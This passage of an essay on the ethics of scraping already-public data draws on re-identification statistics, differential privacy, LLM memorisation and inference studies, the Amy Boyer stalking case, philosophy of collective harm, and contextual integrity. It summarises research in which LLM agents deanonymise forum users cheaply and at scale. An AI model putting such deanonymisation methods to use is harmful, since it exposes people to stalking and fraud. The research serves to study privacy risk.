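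Some companies and statisticians argue that a match proves little when a dataset covers only part of the population, because the record might belong to someone else. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a statistical model that estimates how likely a given match is to be correct. The paper applies it to William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts whose hospital records Sweeney had identified in the 1990s using the same three facts. The model gives her match a 77% chance of being right, which would have risen to 99.8% if the records had also mentioned that he had five children.

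A governor's number of children is public knowledge, but it would have removed nearly all the remaining doubt. Using census data and a model, Rocher and colleagues also estimate that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. Real attackers seldom know 15 facts about a stranger without error, but commercial files can contain many more. The data broker Experian gave one customer access to a file with 248 attributes for each household, covering 120 million Americans.

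Location data follows a similar pattern. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four known points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The proven minimum was only 22%, but a fifth point raised it to 87%.

### Why earlier releases do not make the next one free

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition that limits what a release of data can reveal about any one person. It applies to procedures that add random noise, such as a statistics office publishing slightly altered totals. Compare two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. For every possible set of outputs, the definition requires that:

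chance of the output with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of the output without it

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, including the person changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, so an observer learns very little about whether the record was there. At ε = 5, the factor can be as large as 148. A looser version allows the guarantee to fail with a tiny probability. The US standards agency NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) for people who judge such claims.

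Under the composition rule, the epsilons of releases that draw on the same people's data add up. If one release can change the chances by a factor of up to e^ε₁ and another, with its own random noise, by up to e^ε₂, then the two together can change them by up to e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which equals e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Ten releases with an epsilon of 0.5 each have a total epsilon of 5.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain man is in a clinic's records. The clinic publishes a series of statistics, each with an ε of 0.5, so each can multiply the insurer's odds by up to 1.65. In the worst case, the first release raises the insurer's estimate from 0.10% to 0.16%. After ten releases the estimate could be as high as 12.9%, and an eleventh could raise it to 19.7%. The eleventh can add nearly seven percentage points, about a hundred times as much as the first, although the clinic gave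 both releases the same protection.

These figures are limits, and the real effect may be much smaller. The pattern also reverses once the insurer is nearly certain, because there is little left to learn. But between those extremes, a long history of earlier releases is a reason for more care with the next one. A scraped file of posts has no such limit, because the collector has added no noise and anyone can read what the person wrote.

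### When another copy really adds nothing

Composition assumes that each release can give the observer new information. If the clinic publishes the same table twice without drawing fresh random noise, the second copy reveals nothing more.

The same is true of a fact that everyone who might misuse it already knows. A prime minister's date of birth is in encyclopaedias, so copying it into another dataset doesn't reduce the number of candidates in the linkage calculation or help anyone find the prime minister.

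Collecting public information again adds little only if the earlier copy is as precise and as easy to find as the new one. An official's office telephone number usually meets this condition, but a private person's number that appears once at the bottom of an old document usually doesn't, because most people who might misuse it have never seen it.

Machine learning researchers have tended to treat the whole web as part of the harmless category. A common method is to train a model on scraped web pages without protection, then train it further on sensitive data, such as private messages, with differential privacy. Developers may describe the result as privacy-preserving. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that the guarantee covers only the second set of data, so the model can still repeat what it memorised from the web.

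Their main example is a real person, Peter W., whose phone number OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 had memorised. He had included the number with some technical documents in a report to the government. They imagine a company that builds a messaging assistant on GPT-2 and protects its users' messages with an ε of 0.1. The assistant then completes the words "The phone number of Peter W. is" with his number. The company could truthfully reply that its guarantee held, because his number was never in the data it had promised to protect, but that might not satisfy him.

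Other people never meant to publish anything. GPT-2's training data included a log of several thousand chat messages in which a group discussed sensitive political topics, probably without knowing that anyone was recording them. Tramèr and colleagues compare the developer to someone who collects a person's scattered details and posts them in one convenient place. They disagree with the view that whoever put the log online did the damage, and they call their position a moral judgment, not a legal one.

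How much a model adds depends on how easy the information already was to find. If a search engine already returned Peter W.'s number to anyone who typed his name, GPT-2 added little to what a stranger could do. It added more if the number was buried in a long document that few people would open. The researchers accept that some public sources, such as Wikipedia, probably pose little risk, and suggest testing whether models can learn enough from a careful selection of such sources.

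### Old posts and new tools

A stored copy can also become more revealing over time. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used 520 Reddit profiles with comments from 2012 to early 2016, years before chatbots could analyse them. The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could work out about eight traits, including age, location, income and relationship status, then asked nine language models to do the same.

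GPT-4, the best of these, matched the human readers' answer on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. The researchers estimate that the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast. They illustrate the method with a commuter who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated mainly with Melbourne. After they ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other personal details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

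The users never confirmed the answers, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful readers. The team also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. But developers have since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models.

Guessing that someone is a married teacher in Melbourne doesn't identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could go further and match an account to a person. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave a summary of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between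 one and four dollars.

In a larger experiment, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they limited the system to high-confidence answers, 99% of which were right, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method found 0.1% at the same accuracy.

Identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows, so small tests can mislead. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give the example of a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. They predict that it would be right only 21% of the time among 10,000. The performance of Lermen's system fell much less. With 90% of its answers correct, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

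The people in these experiments were unusual because they had publicly linked their accounts. People who want to stay anonymous probably reveal less, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for that reason. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be sure of them.

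Both collectors and objectors can use these results. A collector can point out that anyone can now run a better model on comments archived long ago, and that leaving them out of a new dataset will not prevent this. That is a fair point about text that really is in the archives, but a better model also gets more out of every new post. In another of Lermen's experiments, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match the halves. With 90% of its answers correct, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. These were different people, and those who mentioned more films may have been easier to recognise for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that a collection that adds a few dull remarks to a person's file can make the whole file easier to trace.

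Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on practical obscurity, the protection a fact has because finding it takes effort. A judgment made in 2020 about which details were too obscure to add harm may therefore be wrong now.

### Current data and new uses

People are sometimes safer because old copies of their data are out of date. Suppose a woman moves to another town to get away from a violent former partner. Every existing copy of her details gives her old address, so the 50 earlier holders in the leak example could all suffer a breach without him learning where she lives. If a new crawl picks up her new address from a sports club's website, the added harm is as great as if nobody had ever collected anything about her.

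A new use of the same data can have a similar effect. People posted photos for their friends or employers, and search engines and archives had copied many of them long before Clearview AI did. But those copies didn't let a police officer photograph a stranger and find other pictures of the same face, along with the pages they came from. Clearview's contribution was the matching, so counting earlier copies is little help in judging what the company added. A second face-search company would add less, although it might sell to customers the first had turned away.

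### A fact that others already knew

Amy Boyer's colleagues knew where she worked. In July 1999, according to EPIC's *The Amy Boyer Case*, Liam Youens contacted Docusearch, a company that sold personal information over the internet. The company sold him her Social Security number, home address and workplace address. On 15 October he shot her dead outside her workplace, according to the law-firm note *internet private investors could be liable for acts of a stalker*.

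Not all of this was public information. Docusearch had taken the Social Security number from a credit reporting agency without Boyer's consent. Her workplace address could be found, but only with some effort. According to Information Today, a subcontractor made a phone call to get it and allegedly lied about who she was and why she was calling.

Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued, and a federal court asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court to settle several points of state law. In *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003), the state court held that a workplace the public can readily observe is not private, so selling its address could not count as intruding on Boyer's seclusion. But it also held that Docusearch had a duty to take reasonable care before disclosing her information, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable risks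 of such sales. The court did not decide whether Docusearch had broken that duty.

Youens might have found the workplace on his own, for example by following Boyer from home. That possibility reduces the estimate of what the sale added, but not to zero, since he went to a company for the address and used it within three months. The number of harmless people who already knew the address made no difference to his chances of finding it. Docusearch could have asked Youens why he wanted the address, whereas someone who publishes a searchable file of names and workplaces gives the information to everyone who looks and never learns who they are.

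## Test the step from "it makes no difference" to "it is permissible"

Some new collections add far less harm than Docusearch's sale did. When someone copies a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, the added harm may be close to zero. But to conclude from this that the copying is permissible, we also need premise 3, that a collection which adds no harm is permissible. Philosophers have argued about claims of this form since the 1970s.

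The premise appeals most to consequentialists, who judge an act only by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. If the results are the same either way, consequentialists seem to have no grounds to object. But a large group can do great harm through acts that each seem to change nothing, and many consequentialists want to condemn those acts too.

### The bandits and the beans

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003), Jonathan Glover noticed that this excuse can defend almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer.

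In Glover's main example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits plan another raid, but some now have moral doubts, so they change their method. Each plate holds 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the difference a single bean makes to a meal. The villagers go as hungry as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

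Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. If 100 acts of the same kind together cause a noticeable harm, and the harm is a matter of degree, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit is therefore responsible for a hundredth of 100 lunches, or one lunch, as in the first raid. Glover does not extend this to elections, where a vote either decides the result or has no effect on it. He is also inclined to count an act as harmless if so few people join in that nobody ever notices the total harm.

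Like the raid, scraping takes a little from each of many people, and the harm to any one of them can look negligible. But if a file raises the chance of being defrauded by 1 in 100,000 for each of ten million people, about 100 more of them will be defrauded.

The comparison also fails because copying data does not use it up. The bandits ate 10,000 beans, and it is natural to divide that loss among them. When 50 companies copy a post, dividing the author's loss of privacy equally would misjudge how much each company contributed to it. The company that first publishes a searchable file may cause nearly all the exposure and the 50th almost none, or the 50th may supply the birth date that finally identifies someone.

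In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) raises a more general objection to equal shares. Suppose four people are about to rescue 100 trapped miners without your help, and you could save ten other people on your own. Saving the ten is better, because they will die without you and the miners will live either way. Counting equal shares favors joining the miners' rescue instead, because your share of it would be 20 lives. A share of what a group does can therefore be a poor guide to what any member should do.

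The bandits also take the beans at gunpoint, and robbing someone of one bean is wrong however little the victim misses it. That wrong probably gives the story some of its force. People who think copying posts without asking is wrong in itself don't need Glover's arithmetic, but they do need an account of what the people who wrote the posts had agreed to.

Scrapers can use up people's willingness to post in public. In another of Parfit's examples, many fishermen share a lake, and each who catches as much as he can reduces the others' catches only trivially. But they all do this, and within a few seasons they cannot feed their families. Similarly, one more scraper has a trivial effect on whether people lock their accounts or websites block crawlers, but hundreds of scrapers may have a large effect.

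### The harmless torturers

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim and one switch. Each turn of the switch worsens the pain too slightly to notice, but after a thousand turns the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

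Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he did under the old system, and offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of each of a thousand people, and the total is large. The other is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit relies on the group explanation because of a further case. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He presses his button, knowing that nobody will feel the difference. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* sets the natural pain equal to 999 of the tiny shocks, so that the victims end up in exactly as much pain as a full team of torturers would have caused. Parfit is inclined to think that the lone torturer acts wrongly, but says he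 knows many people who disagree.

Those who excuse the lone torturer but condemn the thousand must think it matters where the rest of the pain came from. By the same reasoning, they would excuse someone who repeats a fact that became widely known by accident. They would have less reason to excuse a scraper who points to other scrapers, because people doing the same thing caused the earlier exposure.

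The torturers are an imperfect model of scraping too. They produce only pain, whereas scrapers also supply search engines and journalists, so anyone judging scraping has to weigh those benefits against the harm. The turns of the switch are also interchangeable, but a particular post may be the only one that could identify its author.

### Two killers and one victim

A different pair of Parfit's cases fits exact copies of a published file better. In one, X tricks a man into drinking a fatal poison, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would have died if only one of them had acted, so neither made the difference between life and death. Parfit says that both acted wrongly because they killed him together. He defines the group that harms someone as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y.

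Fifty companies that each publish the same file meet this definition. A person's details would have stayed hidden only if none of the 50 had published the file, so every company, including the last to publish, belongs to the group that exposed those details.

In Parfit's next version, X poisons the man as before, but Y kills him only because the man is about to die anyway and because killing him will save someone else's life. If X had not used the poison, Y would have left the man alone. X could have prevented the death by himself, so X alone is responsible for it, and Y does what he ought to do.

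This suggests asking anyone who arrives late whether they would have collected the data if nobody else had. A company that was going to scrape a site anyway, and happened to come second, is in Y's position in the original story. A medical researcher who would never have exposed anyone's records, and uses a file only because it is already public and could save lives, is closer to Y in the revised story.

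Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, doubts that membership of a group can explain as much as Parfit wants it to. She asks why an act that has no effect on the harm belongs to the set of acts that cause it. She adds that Parfit later admitted that his rules for membership left out the very acts he wanted to include. With a thousand torturers, for instance, many different groups could have made a noticeable difference by stopping, so there is no single smallest group. The rule gives a clear answer for the 50 companies, but Nefsky's question about why membership matters applies to them too.

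### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism without appealing to groups. He argues that people who say "my act makes no difference" usually know only that it probably doesn't.

His main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order. But the order depends on the day's total, and a customer who doesn't know that total has a 1 in 25 chance of bringing it to a multiple of 25, in which case the farm raises and kills 25 more birds. For any such number *n*:

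expected harm of one purchase = (1/*n*) × *n* chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't change the customer's expected effect. If each crate held 1,000 birds, the customer would be much less likely to change the order, but would affect 40 times as many birds if they did.

The same reasoning can apply to collectors. Suppose that each time another 25 collectors copy posts from a set of health forums, the moderators of one more forum put it behind a login, and 25,000 readers lose access. A collector who doesn't know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering a login requirement, so the expected loss is 1,000 readers. That expected loss makes "I probably made no difference" a poor defence, even though it would be true.

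Kagan accepts an exception when you know that your purchase won't change what the butcher orders. Suppose a reliable informant tells you that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens today, so yours will be the 67th, and that he will order two crates whether or not you buy it. Consequentialists then have no objection to your purchase unless it encourages others. A collector is in a similar position if they have carefully checked what is already available, but not if they merely assume that "everything has been scraped."

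The calculation also depends on the chance being about 1 in *n*, and Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues that it is often far smaller. If there is only one forum and hundreds of collectors are on their way to it, the 25th will arrive even if one of them stays away, so refusing only delays the closure a little. Kagan's butcher is different because he keeps ordering, so each new group of 25 customers harms more birds. A collector should therefore ask whether the harm can happen again, as when criminals defraud more people every year, or can happen only once, as when a secret file is first made public.

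Very small risks still matter when many people take them or one person takes them often. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If every component of every reactor had that chance of causing a catastrophe each day, one would soon happen. Running a crawler on the same sites every night repeats small risks in much the same way.

### Harms without a trigger

Kagan's method works only if some act might make a difference to the outcome, and no single turn of the switch on the torturers' machine seems to make one. He replies that such a machine is impossible. If the victim is asked at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no at zero and yes at 1,000, so his answer must change at some setting. That setting must feel different from the one before it, so whoever turned the switch there caused a noticeable harm.

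Julia Nefsky disputes this. In her version of the case, each setting feels the same as the next, yet the pain is real by the end. She also argues, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, that a tiny change in the cause of a harm need not change the harm at all. One more car journey, for example, might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse.

The way people use vague words gives her position some support. Nobody can say which grain of sand turns a few into a heap, and the victim's answer may change at setting 412 only because he has to change it somewhere. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends consequentialism by arguing that such cases are always misdescribed. Either many of the acts make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is much the same in either case.

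Most of the harms people fear from scraping have triggers. A thief gets into a server, a stalker finds an address, or a new fact narrows the candidates for an anonymous account to one. Kagan's approach suits these harms well because each trigger is an event with a probability, although we have to estimate that probability from evidence rather than assume it is 1 in *n*. Nefsky's picture fits the slow growth of caution among people who post. Someone may gradually stop mentioning her health or her politics online as she learns how much others copy, though perhaps no single scraper changed what she writes.

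Nefsky also raises an objection that applies even where there are triggers. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who owns an old car and occasionally drives it to the woods for a hike. One trip by each may produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. Anyone who judges single acts only by their expected effects must then condemn both trips or neither. They must also reach the same verdict on a student who copies a forum once and a company that makes an identical copy every night, if each copy carries the same risks and benefits. To judge the company more severely, they would have to look at its conduct as a whole.

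### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Saying that someone else will collect the data, unlike saying that it has already been collected, is a prediction and may be wrong. If a dataset would harm 1,000 people and there is an 80% chance that somebody else will publish it, refusing to publish still prevents 200 expected harms. Delay also has some value, since people may delete their posts or move house in the meantime.

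The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this excuse in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. When George objects to such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples who will work harder.

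A consequentialist would apparently have to tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that George cannot treat his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation about what other people will do.

Glover is less sympathetic to this kind of reply. He discusses a principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me, and objects that other people may suffer so that I can keep my hands clean. But he also thinks that the argument "someone else will do it" usually leaves out some effects of the choice. A scientist who takes a weapons job gives up the chance to do something useful, makes the work more respectable among colleagues, and can no longer criticise it without looking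 like a hypocrite. A public refusal may have a small influence in the other direction. If the scientist takes the job planning to work slowly, years of pretence may damage his honesty elsewhere. Glover admits that these effects will not always be enough reason to refuse, for example when the scientist is obscure, poor and unlikely to find any other work.

Dataset builders can make a version of the colleague's argument, that if they don't publish a file, someone more careless will. This works only if a careful dataset satisfies people who would otherwise have made a careless one. George keeps the other chemist out by taking the only opening at his laboratory, but a careful scraper doesn't keep a careless one out, because both can copy the same website. The Bluesky researchers who anonymised 235 million posts did not prevent later files that named the authors. The argument suits an employee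 better than a company, because an engineer who refuses to write a crawler will probably be replaced by one person, as George would be.

*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to cause a harm no matter what you do, it is sensible to give up pointless attempts at cooperation, and the fault lies with the others. That seems right when the certainty is real. But it doesn't give permission to people who help make the harm certain, such as companies that each defend their scraping by pointing to the rest.

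### The fairness complaint

Some companies care less about whether their copying adds harm than about whether their rivals went unpunished for the same thing. Meta's complaint that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data has some force, because a regulator should have a good reason for treating similar conduct differently. If a regulator stops Meta and leaves the others alone, the companies that moved fastest keep their models while Meta gains nothing by waiting, and other companies would learn not to wait.

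But regulators can treat companies equally without letting all of them scrape. They could stop everyone from now on. They could also make the early collectors delete data, retrain their models or pay the people concerned. Of these policies, only letting every company scrape takes more from the public. If one company holds a set of posts and two rivals are allowed to collect them too, three companies hold the posts instead of one, and the burden of making the companies equal falls on the people who wrote them.

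Equal restraint has a weakness, because a ban on new collection leaves earlier collectors with their advantage, and that is a reason to add a remedy. A latecomer that objects only to the unfairness should be equally satisfied whether its rivals lose the data or it gets the data too. If it asks only for permission to catch up, it is using its rivals' conduct as a precedent.

AI companies do object when others copy from them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot model that alarmed its American competitors. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* (Sherman, 2025) recounts how OpenAI and Microsoft began to investigate whether DeepSeek had built it using "unauthorized" access to OpenAI data. DeepSeek was suspected of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI itself had allegedly scraped New York Times articles and transcribed more than a million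 hours of YouTube videos, in many cases without explicit permission. Sherman calls the reaction hypocrisy, though he warned at the time that what DeepSeek had done was uncertain.

The inconsistency weakens OpenAI's position, but it could mean either that DeepSeek was entitled to the answers or that OpenAI was not entitled to the articles. OpenAI could argue that the cases differ because anyone who uses its paid service accepts terms that restrict copying, but Sherman notes that some of OpenAI's own scraping directly broke other companies' terms. OpenAI's reaction is also hard to reconcile with the view that copying is harmless whenever the owner keeps the original, since OpenAI still had all its data.

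Fairness can also be a reason not to scrape what others have already scraped. Nefsky mentions the passenger who rides the subway without paying. The lost fare will not affect the service, but the passenger can ride only because others pay. A scraper similarly relies on people continuing to post publicly, which they do partly because many organisations that could copy everything choose not to.

Glover thinks such complaints have force only when someone's conduct makes things worse for others. A man who stops pushing a stalled car makes the rest push harder, but a citizen who stays home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) replies that people who care about fairness may think it wrong to leave the work to others even when those others are no worse off. On Glover's stricter view, Meta has a valid complaint if it loses customers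 by holding back, and the people whose posts it wants have one if its copying puts them at risk.

### Why the order of wrongs should not decide

Now suppose that the earlier collection was wrong. A company scrapes a dating site without permission and publishes the profiles. The following week, a second company copies the same profiles, adds almost no harm, and claims it did nothing wrong. Both companies did the same thing for the same reasons, but by this argument the second is excused only because the other got there first.

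The site's users lost protection during that week without doing anything to give it up. If the second company may copy their profiles because the first one did, then people who have already been wronged have a weaker claim than people who haven't, and each new wrong weakens their claim further. The first company could even cite its own publication to justify taking another copy.

Small additions can build up in the same way. A rule might allow any collection that raises a person's risk by no more than 10% over its current level. After 25 collections that all obey this rule, the risk could be nearly 11 times what it was at the start (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8), because each collector measures the increase from the level of risk the last one left.

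One solution is to measure the harm of new collection against the situation before any wrongful collection, so that a second company cannot cite the first company's scraping in its own defence. The drawback is that this exaggerates what refusal can achieve today, since the profiles will stay public either way. Both comparisons are useful if kept separate, because comparing with the present situation shows how much harm refusal would prevent, while comparing with the original one shows whether the collector's excuse depends on somebody else's wrong.

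Precedents also have effects of their own. Glover describes spirals, in which each act makes others more likely to act in the same way. When people start to sell a currency, for instance, confidence falls and more people sell. A company that defends its scraping by citing earlier scrapers becomes an example for the next company to cite. Kagan also says that an act's influence on other people is often significant and may be decisive. A collector who counts only the direct effects of one more copy therefore leaves out part of the difference that copy makes.

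None of this applies if the earlier collection was legitimate. Someone who copies a speech from an archive the speaker helped create isn't taking advantage of a wrong.

### What changes once a secret is out

The best reply to all these objections is that less is at stake once a secret is out. If every newspaper has printed a minister's private letter, a historian who refuses to quote it protects nobody. A moral rule that didn't account for this would require people to make sacrifices that help no one.

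Parfit makes a similar point about good deeds. A thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in the desert. The cart is now full, so if you add another pint, a pint will run down the drain. Parfit says you have no moral reason to add yours. By the same logic, someone who knows that a harm is complete can no longer reduce it by holding back.

If refusing to collect the data prevents nothing, that removes one reason for restraint, but others may remain. Parfit's rule is for people who help. If it also covered people who harm, it would excuse a man who kills a victim he knows someone else has poisoned, and Parfit condemns that man. People who think late collectors can still do wrong may therefore accept that refusal prevents nothing and object on other grounds, such as that the collectors are joining in a wrong or ignoring what the victims want.

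The reply also covers only the specific fact that is already public, and only if the people who might misuse it can already find it easily. Even then, it usually means that further collection adds less harm, not that it adds none. That reduction can still change the verdict. Suppose a fraud study would protect about 100 people but needs a dataset that would expose 1,000 others to a comparable harm. The study would do more harm than good. If the same data were already so easy to find that the study would add only ten victims, the benefit would outweigh the harm. A company that wants the same data to sell advertising can claim the same reduction in risk, but its use offers much less benefit to weigh against the remaining harm.

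## Ask whether people have accepted the collection

Comparing harms with benefits leaves out whether people agreed to have their posts copied. Some defenders of scraping say that anyone who still posts has accepted it. If that were true, collectors would hardly need to argue about added harm, since people can agree to things that harm them.

### Knowing, expecting, risking and consenting

A nurse leaves her bicycle outside a railway station every day because walking would add 40 minutes to her journey. She knows that thieves work there and expects to lose the bicycle sooner or later, so she bought a cheap one. A thief would be right to say that she knew the risk, but neither her knowledge nor her decision to park there gives him permission to take the bicycle.

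Consent differs from the other three because it changes what somebody else is entitled to do. People can also consent to something they don't expect to happen. A man who lets a hospital use his records for research has agreed to that use even if he assumes nobody will ever open them.

People sometimes consent through what they do. A rugby player who walks onto the pitch accepts tackles, although nobody asks her before each one. Tackling is part of the game she chose to play, the rules limit it, and she can stop playing without losing much. She does not accept punches, even if she knows the other team often throws them.

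Someone who posts on an open network plausibly accepts that strangers will read the post, reply to it and perhaps mock it, because the network exists for that. It is harder to say that they accept having the post copied into a commercial dataset, even if they know that companies do this. Refusing can also mean losing income for a freelancer who finds clients through social media. And a woman whose friend uploads a photo of her has done nothing that could count as acceptance.

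### The trouble with "public"

Collectors often avoid the question of consent by pointing out that the material was public. A researcher who released OkCupid dating profiles, for example, told critics that the data was already public. Hartzog (2019) objects in *The Public Information Fallacy* that "public" has no settled meaning in law or policy, so people who rely on the word are often guessing.

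He finds that people use the word "public" in three ways. Some use it as a description, meaning that anyone can reach the information, that many people know it, or that it matters to society. Others just mean "not private". The third use is for information that an authority has designated as public, such as records a government opens to inspection.

Suppose 14 people have read a post on a small forum for people with epilepsy. Few people know of the post, it is of no general interest, and no authority has designated it as public. It is public only in the sense that anyone could access it. If a collector calls it public because it is "not private", the argument is circular, since the dispute is about whether the post deserves privacy. Hartzog notes that "freely accessible" is the most useful definition for anyone who wants to justify broad surveillance, because it depends on who could have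 seen something, not who did.

He thinks people rely much more on practical obscurity. Diners discuss sensitive matters in restaurants because the strangers around them are probably not listening. A microphone under every table would change what the diners risk, even though people nearby could always have overheard them. Many posts are obscure in the same way.

Hartzog accepts that some things are public by almost any definition, such as the Super Bowl half-time show. He also says that if everything is private then nothing is, and he values journalism and research that use public information. He wants people who call something public to say what they mean and to defend the value judgment behind it. That judgment is easy to defend for a senator's post to two million followers and much harder to defend for the post on the epilepsy forum.

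### How contextual integrity works

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity partly because older theories of privacy barely covered information gathered in public. In her theory, a transfer of information respects privacy if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship. She doesn't equate privacy with secrecy or control over one's information.

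Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things that we must specify before we can judge a transfer:

- the subject, or the person whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the terms of transfer, which she calls the transmission principle, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "for sale"

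Suppose a woman posts on the epilepsy forum under a pseudonym. She says she had a seizure at work and hasn't told her manager, and asks whether a new dose makes anyone else this tired. Anyone can read the forum without logging in. A company then scrapes it and sells the collection.

| | Before scraping | After scraping |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A patient asking for advice | The same woman, now also a possible employee or customer |
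| Sender | The woman herself | The company that scraped the forum |
| Recipient | Other members and passing readers | Anyone who buys the collection |
| Type of information | One question about symptoms | The same question, stored with everything else she has posted there |
| Terms of transfer | Given in return for advice, and she can delete it | Sold without her knowledge, and kept if she deletes the original |

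Scraping a post doesn't change its words, so someone who asks only whether the post was public will see no difference. In a similar example from Nissenbaum, a company that records ten of your shopping trips learns things that ten people who each glance into your trolley on a different day do not.

A change in the table doesn't prove that the new transfer is wrong. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise between many interests. But she would let a new practice overturn them if it better serves the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and the purposes of the setting.

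It is easy to overlook the purpose of the setting, which for the epilepsy forum is to let patients learn from each other. If members fear that employers will buy their posts, they will ask fewer questions, and people who only read the forum will learn less too. That counts heavily against selling the posts to a company that screens job applicants. A university team that scrapes the forum to find unreported side effects, and publishes only totals, has a much better case. Nissenbaum herself accepts that public health can sometimes outweigh a patient's wishes.

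The theory has acknowledged weaknesses. Some new practices have no older equivalent to compare them with, and Nissenbaum concedes that norms may have become established only because they suit the powerful. She also increasingly thinks she should add the use of the information as a sixth item, because a company can get data for new purposes by buying the firm that holds it.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* makes the more practical objection that a theory this complex puts individuals with a grievance at a disadvantage in court against well-funded companies that litigate often. Dataset builders could exploit the same complexity by filling in the table with conveniently broad terms, such as "researchers" for the recipient and "language data" for the type of information. An ethics reviewer can reduce this risk by filling in the table independently and comparing the two versions.

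### Whether one accepted transfer justifies the next

The "food chain" in the title of Nissenbaum's paper refers to companies inferring more revealing information from simple data. The retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. Those customers may have accepted that Target knew what they had bought, but they were shocked that it knew about the pregnancies.

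Companies often assume that if they hold the original data legitimately, they may use any conclusions they draw from it. Nissenbaum replies that norms do not automatically carry over from the data to the conclusions, or from the conclusions back to the data. She compares this to ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that farmers can use harmlessly. Nobody would defend building a bomb with it on the grounds that each ingredient was harmless. The danger of the bomb can also justify limits on the fertiliser, and in 2011 the US government proposed requiring buyers of more than a certain amount to register.

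She says something similar about information a company could get elsewhere. Suppose the norms allow Facebook to know a user's sexual orientation only if the user posts it. There is still a presumption against Facebook learning it from a data broker, even though it could.

Likewise, a broker's copy of the woman's forum post doesn't show that she accepted that copy or the next one. The broker's failure to ask her also doesn't make later use wrong if, for example, a researcher asks her permission and gets it.

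### The case for free reuse

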